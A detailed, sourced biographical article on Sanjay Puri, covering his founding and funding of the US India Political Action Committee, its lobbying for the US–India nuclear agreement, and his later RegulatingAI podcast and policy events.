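# Sanjay Puri: from founding the US India Political Action Committee to hosting the RegulatingAI podcast

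## Puri's business career and the founding of USINPAC

Sanjay Puri is an Indian-American businessman and political organiser in the Washington area. He founded the US India Political Action Committee (USINPAC), which raises money for candidates and presses Congress on issues that affect India and Indian Americans. Two decades later he began working on artificial intelligence regulation, first through a podcast and then a nonprofit. Much of the published material about him comes from his own organisations, though readers can check USINPAC's finances against federal filings.

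The main dates in his career are these:

- 1993: Puri founds Optimos, an information technology company in Virginia.
- September 2002: he founds USINPAC.
- 2005–2008: USINPAC campaigns for the US–India nuclear agreement, which reopened civilian nuclear trade with India.
- 2014: Optimos changes hands.
- 2023: Puri starts a podcast on AI regulation, out of which the nonprofit RegulatingAI grows.

### PACs, lobbying and charities

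A political action committee, or PAC, collects money from individuals and gives it to candidates for office. A federal PAC reports regularly to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign-finance law, and must name its larger donors. One person may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year. An established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, and the primary and general elections count separately.

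Lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials to support or oppose a particular measure. It need not involve giving money to candidates, and many organisations lobby without having a PAC. USINPAC both lobbied and funded candidates under one name.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity or educational nonprofit whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may not support candidates and may do only limited lobbying. USINPAC accurately calls itself a "nonprofit political organization", but it is not a charity, because supporting candidates is part of its purpose. Gifts to a PAC are not deductible.

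### Optimos

Puri has an MBA in finance from George Washington University, according to *Sanjay Puri*, a speaker's biography from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH. Other accounts say he also earned an earlier degree from Gujarat University in India and worked at the World Bank. Neither detail appears in that biography or in the much longer one on USINPAC's *Our Leadership* page.

Puri's company, Optimos, sold technology services to the US government. USINPAC lists the Library of Congress, the Federal Reserve, the National Archives, the US Mint and the National Labor Relations Board among its clients. A profile in The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, dates the company's founding to 1993 and mentions an office in Pune, India. It also describes a small-business research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an interactive tool to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. According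 to USINPAC's biography, Puri's career as an entrepreneur began with an NIH grant in 1994. The two dates may simply be those of the company's founding and its first grant.

Puri ran Optimos alongside USINPAC for more than a decade, and told The Economic Times that he was "equally passionate" about business and politics. He also founded and led the Alliance for US India Business (AUSIB), a trade organisation.

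### Why an Indian-American committee

USINPAC began a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the weeks after the attacks, assailants beat and in some cases killed Sikhs and other South Asians whom they took for Muslims or Arabs, and stronger hate-crime law became one of the committee's causes. Relations with India gave Indian Americans another reason to organise. *An Emerging Lobby*, Popat, Prakash and Pal's University of Michigan study of campaign contributions, points to India's nuclear tests of 1998. The United States responded with sanctions, and the effort to lift them drew many Indian Americans into politics.

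Indian Americans had money but hardly any political representation. After Dalip Singh Saund of California entered the House in the 1950s, no other Indian American won a seat in Congress until Bobby Jindal of Louisiana in 2004. Kirk (2008), in *Indian-Americans and the U.S.–India Nuclear Agreement*, cites a 2002 estimate that Indian Americans had given $8 million to federal campaigns over the previous three elections. He also quotes a 2001 history that called the community "seen, rich, but unheard". Kirk attributes this partly to long-standing divisions among its associations by profession, language and culture, with doctors and hotel owners, for example, having their own groups. USINPAC wanted to be the national body that united them. ORF's *The Indian diaspora's political efforts in the United States* quotes its stated aim of offering "a national platform for local leaders and organizations".

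USINPAC's model was pro-Israel lobbying, above all the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). Indian Americans' interest in that model predated USINPAC. Hathaway's *Washington's new strategic partnership* recounts that in the early 1990s Gopal Raju, publisher of the newspaper *India Abroad*, asked Representative Stephen Solarz how Indian Americans could gain influence. Solarz told him to hire an Indian American who had interned in Congress. Raju could not find one, so Solarz suggested hiring someone from AIPAC.

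It is harder to establish how much direct help Jewish organisations gave USINPAC at its founding. According to a critical article carried by South Asia Citizens Wire, the group started with "close support and encouragement" from AIPAC and the American Jewish Committee (AJC). The article quotes an AJC official who wanted to help the Indian group become more effective. Cooperation soon afterwards is well documented. Press Trust of India's *Lobbying by America's Indian, Jewish groups highly effective* (2003), a summary of a Washington Post report, describes an alliance between the two communities, which increasingly saw international terrorism as a common enemy.

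Puri's group adopted AIPAC's aim of influencing Congress on behalf of another country's interests, but added a political action committee, which could give money to candidates. The "PAC" in AIPAC's name stands for "Public Affairs Committee", and at that time AIPAC lobbied but gave no money to candidates itself.

Puri is usually the only founder named in accounts of USINPAC. A USINPAC page gives his title as "Chairman and Founder", but it also describes Vikram Chauhan, a technology consultant, and Dolly Kapoor, a marketing executive, as co-founders.

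### How the committee worked

USINPAC began by raising money from individuals. It took in $20,550 in contributions in the first three months of 2006, and ProPublica's *USINPAC April 2006 Quarterly Report* shows no unitemised contributions, meaning that the committee listed every donor by name. The law requires this only for people who give more than $200 in a year, so the money probably came from fairly large gifts rather than many small ones.

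The committee then gave to candidates of both parties. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from Usinpac to Grassley Committee, Inc* lists three gifts to Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee: $1,000 in January 2003, $4,000 in March and $5,000 in May. The $10,000 total equals the legal maximum for a primary and a general election combined. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from Usinpac to Swati Dandekar for Congress* shows that the committee gave $10,000 to Dandekar, an Indian-born Iowa Democrat, in September 2013 and got $5,000 back the following August. She had lost her primary in June, and a candidate who loses a primary cannot keep money meant for the general election, which would explain the refund.

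USINPAC also organized events, including a day of talks on Capitol Hill in February 2003 with members of the India Caucus, a group of House members interested in India and Indian Americans. Receptions brought donors and lawmakers together. The group also argued for its policy positions at congressional briefings, which are informal sessions for lawmakers and their staff rather than official committee hearings. According to USINPAC, Surabhi Garg ran fundraising and operations from the start.

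Politicians quickly noticed USINPAC. The Washington Times (2003) reported in December that Puri had posted comments from Howard Dean, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, on the group's website. Dean's Democratic rivals soon sent position papers to Puri's office in Tysons Corner, Virginia. Puri thought the Republicans were clumsier and more interested in raising money from his mailing list than in Indian issues, and he was still waiting for a position paper from President Bush.

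USINPAC has claimed to represent 2.7 million Indian Americans in The Economic Times, over 3.2 million on its leadership page and more than 4 million in its description of itself. These figures follow the growth of the whole Indian-American population, which Popat and colleagues put at 1.9 million in 2000 and more than 4.9 million in 2023, and are not counts of members or donors.

### The money

Asia Times reported in September 2003 that USINPAC had given $50,000 to seven politicians early that year. Another figure in circulation, $162,286 for 2002–03, is for money raised, not given. By June 2006, the committee had given over $200,000 to congressional candidates, according to the New York Times article *Indian-Americans Test Their Clout on Atom Pact*, which the Council on American-Islamic Relations later reposted.

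Federal filings make most of this plausible. According to ProPublica's *Usinpac*, which reproduces the committee's reports to the FEC, the committee received $55,737 in 2002 and spent $23,013 in total. Most of the $50,000 must therefore have been given in 2003, as Asia Times reported, and the gifts to Grassley fit that timing. But Asia Times also reported that five of the seven recipients won their races, and there was no regular federal election in 2003, so its count may include gifts connected with the November 2002 elections. If the $162,286 refers to the same committee, it received about $106,500 of that in 2003. The New York Times figure of $200,000 in gifts is also plausible, because the committee's reports for January 2005 to June 2006 alone show about $377,000 in spending of all kinds.

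ProPublica's *USINPAC Leadership Forum* lists Puri as director of a second, non-federal committee, which took in $125,600 and spent $112,909. Non-federal committees work on state and local elections, and the totals below exclude their money.

| Period | Received | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2002 | $55,737 | $23,013 |
| 2005–06 | $432,644 | $466,394 |
| 2007–08 | $296,507 | $312,762 |
| 2011–12 | $35,076 | $37,966 |
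| 2015–16 | $10,467 | $17,723 |
| 2019–20 | $3,901 | $3,407 |
| 2021–22 | $5,198 | $666 |
| January 2023 to 16 October 2024 | $18,135 | $23,235 |

Two rows differ from the published totals. ProPublica gives receipts of $120,703 for 2007–08, but that sum covers only 2008, and the two reports for 2007 add $175,804. The $306 in spending that ProPublica shows for 2021–22 also leaves out 2021.

According to ProPublica's figures, USINPAC's receipts peaked in 2005–06, when the nuclear agreement first went before Congress. Even then the committee was small. Its entire spending, including overheads, equalled about an eighth of one per cent of the $372 million that all PACs gave in that cycle, according to the FEC. By 2011–12, its receipts had fallen to less than a tenth of the peak. They partly recovered before the 2014 elections, when a single report in ProPublica's *Usinpac PRE-PRIMARY Filings*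 showed $27,650, but totalled only $10,467 for the whole of 2015–16. ProPublica's records show that the committee spent $35 in each of the last two reports for 2020 and had $412.66 left in October 2024.

Popat and colleagues say USINPAC's influence faded at the end of the 2010s because the United States and India had fewer contentious issues between them. USINPAC's income had collapsed well before then. By the same study's estimate, the number of Indian Americans who contributed to campaigns rose from 6,700 in the 2000 cycle to more than 43,000 in 2020, but they were giving through other channels.

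The FEC's *Administrative Fine #2952* shows that the agency fined USINPAC $330 over the report due after the 2014 general election, and that USINPAC paid in full.

### The 2003 amendment on aid to Pakistan

USINPAC's first claimed success in Congress was an amendment to a $3 billion aid package for Pakistan. Asia Times wrote that the committee "put itself on the political map" in May 2003 by successfully lobbying for the amendment. Popat and colleagues repeat this claim and say the amendment made the aid conditional on an end to cross-border terrorism.

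The first version of the text, proposed by Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat in the India Caucus, would have halted American assistance to Pakistan until it stopped cross-border attacks in Jammu and Kashmir and gave up its weapons of mass destruction. Ackerman withdrew it after disputes over the wording. Eni Faleomavaega, the delegate for American Samoa and another caucus member, put forward an alternative.

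In July, the House passed an amendment that, according to Press Trust of India, would require the administration to tell Congress what Pakistan was doing about three problems: terrorist camps in its part of Kashmir, militants' incursions into India, and the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Pakistan would still receive the money if it did nothing, but Congress would have an official account of the failure to use in later debates. The amendment also needed the approval of the Senate and the president to become law.

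Asia Times knew that Ackerman had withdrawn his text but still counted the episode as a show of strength. It argued that he and USINPAC could have pushed the original through and that the White House knew it. This claim is hard to test because the vote never took place. Press Trust of India, following the Washington Post, listed the amendment that did pass as a joint success for the Indian and Jewish groups.

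## The campaign for the US–India nuclear agreement and later advocacy in Washington

USINPAC's next big cause, the US–India nuclear agreement, required Congress to change the law, whereas the 2003 amendment on Pakistan would only have made the administration write a report.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the plan in July 2005. The United States would sell India reactors, fuel and other nuclear power technology. In return, India would separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and open the civilian ones, including 14 reactors, to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. American law barred this trade with India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,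 a treaty that recognises only five nuclear powers, and had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. After the first test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States halted nuclear exports to India and created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Bush could not resume the trade unless Congress exempted India from parts of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

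Nonproliferation specialists feared that an exception for one country would weaken the rules for all. Gary Milhollin, a critic cited in Kirk's 2008 study, argued that if Washington bent the rules for a friend, China could do the same for Pakistan and Russia for Iran. Critics also worried that imported fuel could free India's own uranium for bombs. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *United States And India Nuclear Cooperation Promotion Act Of 2006* (2006), the California Democrat Howard Berman called himself "unabashedly pro-India" but wanted to withhold fuel until India stopped producing material for weapons. The bill that passed the House, summarised in Voteview's *Key Vote 109th Congress > House > Vote 1079* (2006), did not include this condition, but it required the president to report every year on whether imported uranium was affecting India's weapons production.

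### The campaign of 2005–06

By this time USINPAC had replaced its post office box with an office in Washington's K Street lobbying district. It had a full-time legislative staff and claimed more than 27,000 "active members" on its website.

USINPAC began its campaign with lawmakers, holding a discussion of the agreement in late 2005 with Eni Faleomavaega, who had put forward the alternative Pakistan amendment two years earlier. India's ambassador, Ronen Sen, and several members of Congress also attended. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat and longtime ally of India, spoke about energy security. Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, thanked "my good friend, Sanjay Puri" for bringing the community, the embassy and Congress together. In January 2006 USINPAC took a delegation to India to meet government leaders, according to its *Open Letter to Members of Congress*, which Puri signed.

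Kirk reports that USINPAC also sought places for what it called "pro-India witnesses" at hearings of the House International Relations Committee, and that Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, was one of those who testified. Tellis was already a prominent advocate of closer relations with India, so the committee might well have invited him anyway.

The agreement's prospects in Congress were poor that spring. Bush was unpopular, elections were approaching, and one analyst called the agreement "dead in the water" in the House. Tom Lantos, a California Democrat sponsoring the legislation, recommended delaying the vote. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the bill would give the administration "a blank check".

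USINPAC sent issue briefs to congressional offices and asked Indian Americans across the country to sign a petition and contact their representatives. "Frankly, it is a campaign for us, the first of its kind," Puri told The Washington Times in April, as quoted in Rediff's *NRIs can play pivotal role in Indo-US N-deal* (2006). He said the campaign included letters, faxes, calls and briefings for lawmakers and their staff. Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state for political affairs, came to a USINPAC event on Capitol Hill at about the same time.

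USINPAC held fundraisers alongside the briefings. The New York Times counted nine fundraisers and receptions between January and early June. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarising the same article, mentions another that the group was planning for Senator Hillary Clinton, whose support Indian-American leaders considered crucial to winning over other Democrats. On USINPAC's website, donors and callers could see which members of Congress supported the agreement and which were holding out.

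### From a nuclear question to an Indian one

USINPAC called the idea that the agreement would damage international nonproliferation rules a "misconception" and argued that inspections would bring India "into the mainstream". Puri's open letter pointed out that India would more than triple the number of its reactors under IAEA safeguards.

Most of its other arguments were about energy, trade and security. Nuclear power would reduce India's demand for oil and coal, which would hold down fuel prices for Americans, and American companies would find new customers. It also described India as an ally against terrorism and a stable democracy in a dangerous region, in contrast to Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had run a black market in nuclear technology. Lawmakers who knew little about safeguards could find a reason to vote yes among these arguments, and voting no began to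 look like opposing India.

Ed Royce, a California Republican and former co-chair of the India Caucus, made a similar argument during the House debate. He thought the agreement was probably "a wash" for nonproliferation, but that a closer relationship with India was a big advantage. Kirk concludes that for most of its supporters in Congress, the agreement was no longer about nuclear issues at all.

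Bush and Singh had presented nuclear trade as part of a wider partnership from the start, and Burns called the 2005 announcement the "high-water mark" of relations since 1947. USINPAC repeated the Bush administration's message and added that Indian-American voters and donors were paying attention.

### The votes

The House International Relations Committee approved the bill by 37 to 5 in June 2006, after a substantial rewrite. The administration had wanted Congress to approve nuclear trade before the two governments had negotiated the details. Lantos and the committee's Republican chairman, Henry Hyde, changed the bill so that Congress would have to vote again on the finished agreement. Congress therefore voted in both 2006 and 2008.

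| Date | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 26 July 2006 | House passes its bill | 359 | 68 |
| November 2006 | Senate passes its version | 85 | 12 |
| 8 December 2006 | House adopts the joint text | 330 | 59 |
| 27 September 2008 | House approves the finished agreement | 298 | 117 |
| 1 October 2008 | Senate approves the finished agreement | 86 | 13 |

The July figures are from Voteview; Kirk gives 69 votes against, which is one too many. All 12 senators who voted no in November were Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 270*. The December count is from the Congressional Record's *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006). The Senate accepted the joint text the next day by unanimous consent, and Bush signed it on 18 December.

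The July result makes the House look more united than it was. On the same day, a motion to send the bill back with instructions failed by 192 votes to 235, and ProPublica's *House Vote 410* shows that 169 Democrats supported it. The 192 were not all opponents of the agreement, since such motions usually split the House by party and more than a hundred members must have voted both to send the bill back and to pass it.

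Between the two rounds of voting, India had to settle an inspection agreement with the IAEA, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to exempt India from its rules. USINPAC held workshops for people of Indian origin in Britain and France, both members of the group, to encourage them to build similar lobbies there. The group granted the exemption in September 2008, and the US–India nuclear agreement took effect that December. As of June 2012, American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that could make suppliers pay for reactor accidents.

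### How much was due to Puri?

Kirk calls Indian-American mobilisation "the critical factor" behind the 2006 majorities and thinks the bill's opponents would probably have defeated it without that effort. He writes that USINPAC "spearheaded" the national campaign. His case rests largely on the order of events: the bill was in trouble in the spring, Indian Americans mobilised as never before, and the bill passed easily in July.

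But other things changed during those months. The committee's rewrite gave Congress a second vote, and even Berman called the new bill a major improvement. Two weeks before the House voted, bombs on commuter trains in Mumbai killed about 200 people, which strengthened the argument that India and the United States faced a common enemy. Kirk acknowledges that Presidents Clinton and Bush had done much to bring the two countries together. Much of his detail about USINPAC's campaign comes from the group's own website.

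Puri was more modest when Kirk interviewed him in 2007, crediting the wider community, which he said "really cashed in all the chips its members had earned over the years". Kirk's examples support this. The American Association of Physicians of Indian Origin and other groups bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Ashok Mago, a Dallas businessman, claimed to have "delivered" 16 of the bill's original sponsors. Ramesh Kapur, a Democratic fundraiser from Boston, told Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, that Indian Americans were "watching the deal".

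The Caravan's long report *The Indian Lobby In Washington* (2010) focuses on Kapur and the professional lobbyists and mentions USINPAC only briefly. Kapur's organisation described him as "the key person" who had persuaded most Democrats in Congress. His rival Swadesh Chatterjee founded another group solely to get the agreement passed. Brian McCormack, who ran the White House's effort, had to coordinate them all, but some of the activists refused to join the White House's weekly conference calls because their "mortal enemies" would be taking part.

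Businesses and the Indian government were lobbying too. The US-India Business Council, which represented some 300 American companies, set up a coalition, distributed a manual of arguments and got think-tank researchers to write papers answering the nonproliferation groups. From 2005 India paid two Washington firms $60,000 a month each. According to the report Rediff summarised, it had spent $1.3 million on them by April 2006. That was almost three times USINPAC's total spending for 2005–06.

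These efforts are hard to separate because the people behind them worked together. Lobbyists usually took both company representatives and Indian Americans to meetings with congressional staff, and agreed outside the door who would say what. The White House and the lobbyists wanted Indian Americans there so that the agreement would not look like a purely commercial project. If a member moved from USINPAC's list of holdouts to its list of supporters, Puri, a constituent, General Electric or the president may have been responsible. Just after the July vote, one activist told Rediff that the majority exceeded the lobbying groups' most optimistic estimates (*How the vote went*, 2006).

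The best contemporary evidence for Puri's personal role is a speech in the July debate in which Faleomavaega praised him "for all he has done to rally support for this bill". Faleomavaega had worked with USINPAC since 2003 and was not neutral, but he was in a position to know what Puri had done. The record supports describing Puri as the leader of one of the most visible campaigns for the agreement. It does not show that his campaign decided the outcome, or how many votes it changed.

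Later descriptions of Puri's role have been less careful. His own website says he played a "pivotal role" in the agreement's passage, and the chairman of a House subcommittee called his role "instrumental" when introducing him as a witness in 2013. Another witness that day, Walter Lohman of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said "the Indian community" was largely responsible for the agreement's passage.

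### The 2013 testimony

That hearing took place on 13 March 2013 before the Asia and the Pacific subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The official record is the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Rebalance to Asia* (2013). Puri testified as the head of his trade organisation, AUSIB, and left military strategy to the three think-tank experts beside him. He offered four practical proposals:

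- **Universities:** American and Indian institutions should form partnerships. Puri said India needed 500 more universities and 33,000 more colleges within eight years, a market he valued at $50 billion.
- **Teachers:** Indian science and mathematics teachers should come to American schools for short periods, especially in rural and inner-city areas. AUSIB was working with several states on a pilot programme.
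- **Natural gas:** the United States should allow exports to India, which would earn money for American producers and reduce India's dependence on the Middle East.
- **Indian states:** Washington should deal directly with fast-growing states such as Gujarat and Maharashtra when the government in New Delhi was slow to act.

Members also asked Puri about visas, which USINPAC had worked on since its first year. USINPAC says its efforts helped bring more staff to the US embassy in India and funding for a consulate in Hyderabad. It also supported the H-1B programme, which gives skilled workers temporary visas. At the hearing, Puri said the United States should find ways to keep foreign students who earned graduate degrees there, perhaps through a points system. He also objected that an Indian with permanent residence could wait ten years to bring over a spouse.

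Gas exports remained on USINPAC's agenda. India had no free-trade agreement with the United States, so American gas exports to it needed special approval. In 2014 the group supported several bills to loosen the rules and organised a legislative briefing on them.

### Narendra Modi

In his written statement, *Sanjay Puri’s testimony before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2013), Puri asked the United States to begin engaging with Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, whom Washington had shunned since the 2002 riots there. He did not make this request aloud. Puri argued that Modi had won three elections and that India's Supreme Court had found no evidence against him after ten years of investigation. A team appointed by the court, not the court itself, had reported finding no evidence on which to prosecute him.

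Puri had attended Gujarat's investment summit, Vibrant Gujarat, and his website says that he also coordinated a US congressional delegation's participation. After Modi became prime minister in 2014, USINPAC campaigned for him to address Congress. The House speaker, John Boehner, invited him that September with the written support of 100 members. As with the nuclear agreement, it is difficult to say what USINPAC contributed, because Congress had good reasons of its own to invite the leader of the world's largest democracy.

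### AUSIB's trade and education missions

The founding date of AUSIB, which Puri's statement describes as not-for-profit, is uncertain. Kirk writes that Puri launched a "U.S.–India Business Alliance" together with USINPAC in 2002, and Puri was using that name in April 2006. If this was AUSIB under an earlier name, 2002 is a better founding date than 2005, which is also reported.

Sources describe AUSIB's education work in the most detail. AUSIB held large conferences in India in 2011 and 2013, which Puri said drew more than 100 American education and policy leaders and over 1,000 Indian ones. Iowa's three public universities sent senior representatives to the 2013 conference. AUSIB also took a delegation to the farming state of Punjab, whose chief minister met Iowa's agriculture secretary and wanted the two states to exchange farmers.

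Puri's website credits him with more than 25 missions between the two countries and over $300 million in resulting trade. The page does not list the transactions or explain how he arrived at the total. Even a complete list would not show how much of the trade was due to AUSIB, because the companies might have done business without the missions.

### The charge of bias against Pakistan

Critics have accused USINPAC of being anti-Pakistan, pointing to its opposition to direct aid for the Pakistani government and its cooperation with the American Jewish Committee. USINPAC told Asia Times in 2003 that it was "not anti-Pakistan" but looked after Indian interests on Kashmir and other regional issues. It also said American aid to Pakistan should go through non-governmental organisations that supported reform there.

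USINPAC consistently took India's side in disputes between India and Pakistan. In early 2005 it urged 20 members of Congress to sign a letter protesting the proposed sale of F-16 fighters to Pakistan, which the Bush administration went ahead with the following year. During the nuclear campaign, it questioned whether Pakistan's military government was committed to fighting terrorism. Puri sounded milder at the 2013 hearing, where he called Pakistan "a perception problem" in relations with India. He said people in India always asked him why the United States sided with Pakistan and gave it so much money.

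### USINPAC today

USINPAC still exists, but there is little public sign that it lobbies on the scale it did in 2006 or even 2014. It was still reporting to the FEC in October 2024, though it had almost no money left. Its website still carries the nuclear campaign's open letter.

It is also unclear whether Puri still runs the committee. USINPAC's leadership page lists him as chairman, but his own website mentions a "19-year tenure" in that post. If he started in 2002, his tenure would have ended in about 2021, unless he wrote the page while still chairman and never updated it.

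## The move to AI: the podcast, RegulatingAI and Knowledge Networks

Puri's website puts his work on AI ahead of his work on India. Puri's *AI Regulations Expert*, a short introduction on the site, says that after years of work on US–India relations he "has turned his focus" to AI regulation. It also credits him with 21 years as chairman of USINPAC, which suggests that he wrote it in about 2023 and was still chairman then.

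### Earlier contact with AI

On the podcast's page, *Regulating AI*, Puri cites "pioneering work with AI in Alzheimer's diagnosis". This is presumably the interactive diagnostic tool for which Optimos had its NIH grant. The description is plausible, because an interactive diagnostic tool could well have been an expert system, as much medical AI was in the 1990s. These programs asked a series of questions and applied rules taken from specialists. But no record of the grant has turned up to show how the software worked or whether doctors used it.

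His other early connection with AI was Autonebula, a business for transport startups. Puri's *Media Kit* calls it an "AI-based mobility incubator", while his website's introduction calls it an investment firm for connected-transport startups that link the United States and India. It may have both given young companies advice and contacts and bought shares in them. Puri told The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, that Autonebula had worked with around 25 companies and supported software for self-driving cars and trucks. He did not name the companies or say how much money was involved. The site published an article on his views about smart transport in January 2016, so his interest in the subject is much older than the podcast.

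If Autonebula did invest, Puri had a financial interest in how governments regulate self-driving vehicles, which he discussed in the same interview.

### How the podcast works

The podcast, *Regulating AI: Innovate Responsibly*, began in 2023, though the date of the first episode is uncertain. Puri explained his reasons for starting it in the undated American Bazaar interview, which must be from 2024 because he mentions the EU's newly passed AI Act and the coming change of Congress. He said people were discussing innovation and machine learning a lot, but not policy and governance as much. He also wanted to hear from people other than the heads of large companies, "who have a vested interest".

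In most episodes of the *RegulatingAI Podcast*, Puri interviews one guest. The directory Play Podcasts lists the show as weekly, with a median episode length of 35 minutes. Puri records some interviews at conferences, and these tend to be shorter. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he recorded a series of conversations, several under 20 minutes, with guests from organizations including UNICEF, the accounting firm EY and the software company ServiceNow.

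His guests include lawmakers, regulators, academics, campaigners and company executives. Puri's list of earlier episodes includes Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, two of the four senators who led the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI. Young's episode was about the group's policy roadmap.

Three episodes, summarised on Puri's *RegulatingAI Podcast* page in the app Castbox, give an idea of the range:

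- **Scott Wiener**, a California state senator, discussed two of his bills. SB 1047 would have made companies legally liable for dangerous AI systems, and California's governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law, requires AI companies to publish information about their safety practices. Wiener also argued that states should keep the power to regulate AI, against President Trump's executive order seeking federal control.
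- **Mike Hilgers**, Nebraska's attorney general, explained how his state banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material through a law called LB 383, and why crimes involving AI are harder to prosecute than traditional ones.
- **Edward Santow**, a former Australian human rights commissioner, described an algorithm that the country's largest police force used to profile Indigenous young people. He warned that systems built on historical data repeat historical discrimination unless someone corrects for it.

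Santow's episode lasts about 55 minutes. It covers his career, then policy, and ends with a round of quick questions. In the middle, he compares how the EU, the United States and China regulate AI. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, makes the same comparison in his episode.

The podcast's guests include people who want less regulation and people who want more. In May 2026 Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed whether markets could regulate AI better than governments. In an episode that Apple's podcast page dates to 18 December 2025, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology warned that AI companions could harm the mental health of young and isolated users. Carlton was involved in lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI and OpenAI's chief executive.

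### Episodes and audience

The podcast grew fastest in early 2025. Podcast Addict's *Regulating AI* lists 93 episodes on 12 March 2025, and *Regulating AI* (Puri, 2025), a listing on another directory, shows 119 on 11 June. The total was 171 by mid-May 2026. Play Podcasts lists 77 episodes in 2025 and 26 so far in 2026, which leaves 68 for the first two years.

These totals include more than full interviews. Puri's *Regulating AI* listing on the site PodcastAI includes a four-minute item from a December 2024 roundtable. A 19-minute conversation with the journalist Raju Narisetti also seems to have gone out twice, in February and April 2026, under slightly different titles.

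The size of the audience is harder to judge because the larger figures all come from Puri or his organisations. His podcast page lists 9,900 listeners and 26,400 downloads for 41 episodes, about 640 downloads an episode. It showed the same numbers in December 2024, so they are well out of date. In its entry for the Shorty Awards, which honour work on social media, RegulatingAI claimed over 29,000 downloads, listeners in more than 30 countries and a 300% rise in listenership over a year.

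*The World's Premier AI Policy Intelligence Platform*, a Knowledge Networks page written to recruit advisers for a new service, gives a much bigger number. It credits RegulatingAI with more than 100,000 subscribers but does not explain what they subscribe to. The total could include newsletter readers and social media followers, so it is not comparable with the download figures.

The podcast app Castbox shows 14 subscribers and 124 plays for 147 episodes, but most of the audience probably listens or watches elsewhere.

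### The Capitol Hill briefing

Puri then turned the podcast into a nonprofit that could hold events. According to its Shorty Awards entry, the interviews led to invitations to give congressional briefings.

The first well-described briefing took place on Capitol Hill on 29 March 2024. According to The American Bazaar's *RegulatingAI, founded by Indian American Sanjay Puri, hosts congressional briefing*, it had two panels, with speakers from the United States, the EU, India and Africa. Puri spoke on the first, and Michael Taylor, RegulatingAI's government affairs manager, moderated the second. The subjects included privacy, transparency, ethics and how other countries regulate AI.

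The audience included congressional chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants, as well as senior committee staff. They draft bills and advise members on how to vote. Puri said in his interview that RegulatingAI worked with staff because no one could expect every lawmaker to become an AI expert.

The American Bazaar's article, which is based on a press release, does not say which offices sent people or how many came. The date it gives is also a little odd, because it was Good Friday and Congress was in recess. Staff do work during recesses, but the article may have given the date of the announcement instead of the event.

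Puri listed "hearings" among RegulatingAI's activities too. He may have meant giving evidence at committee hearings, or have used the word loosely for briefings.

### The advisory board

In June 2024, Regulating AI (2024) announced an advisory board and named eight members, all of them former politicians:

- **Former heads of government:** Jorge Quiroga, president of Bolivia, and Esko Aho, prime minister of Finland.
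- **A former Indian minister:** Suresh Prabhu, who had held the commerce and railways portfolios.
- **Former members of the US Congress:** Senator Cory Gardner and Representatives Steve Israel, Jim Moran, Steve Stivers and Daniel Donovan.

The Americans came from both parties, like the candidates USINPAC had funded. The board's planned work included developing a framework for AI governance and promoting international cooperation. Quiroga hoped RegulatingAI would bring people together to write rules suited to developing countries.

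In its Shorty Awards entry, RegulatingAI describes its advisory board differently, as "leading AI ethicists, policymakers, and technologists" who guided the choice of guests. The eight people named in the June announcement mainly offered political experience and contacts, and none was known mainly as an ethicist or technologist. RegulatingAI may have added such members later or had a separate board for the podcast.

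It is also unclear how much work the members did. Gardner and Quiroga gave statements for the announcement, and Aho took part in a RegulatingAI panel two years later.

### The Geneva summit

RegulatingAI's best-documented international appearance is at the AI for Good summit, which the ITU organises in Geneva. By the July 2025 summit, Puri was presenting RegulatingAI as part of a larger organisation, Knowledge Networks. The American Bazaar reported that Knowledge Networks produced podcast episodes and online roundtables there. Puri was master of ceremonies on the last day and led sessions on living robots, ecosystem restoration and food security. He also moderated a panel with Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Sania Nishtar, head of the vaccine alliance Gavi.

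Frederic Werner, the ITU's head of strategic engagement, praised Knowledge Networks as a valued partner. His statement and Puri's appear word for word in a Knowledge Networks press release, so the American Bazaar article is not a separate account of the partnership. But Werner spoke under his own name and worked for the ITU, which organised the summit. He was also a guest on the podcast in February 2026, and Lamanauskas discussed the summit in his interview. These details make the relationship with the ITU more credible than a press release alone would.

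### Club de Madrid and the United Nations

RegulatingAI's other main partner is Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers of democracies. The two organizations were working together by December 2024, when the podcast published the short item from a roundtable on AI and green technology.

RegulatingAI (2025) announced that the two organisations would hold a roundtable in New York on 23 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The expected speakers included Danilo Türk, the president of Club de Madrid and a former president of Slovenia, and the former prime ministers Mari Kiviniemi of Finland and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. The announcement came out five days before the event, so it shows only who planned to attend. Club de Madrid keeps a copy on its website, which supports the claim of a partnership. Löfven was also a guest on the podcast the following April.

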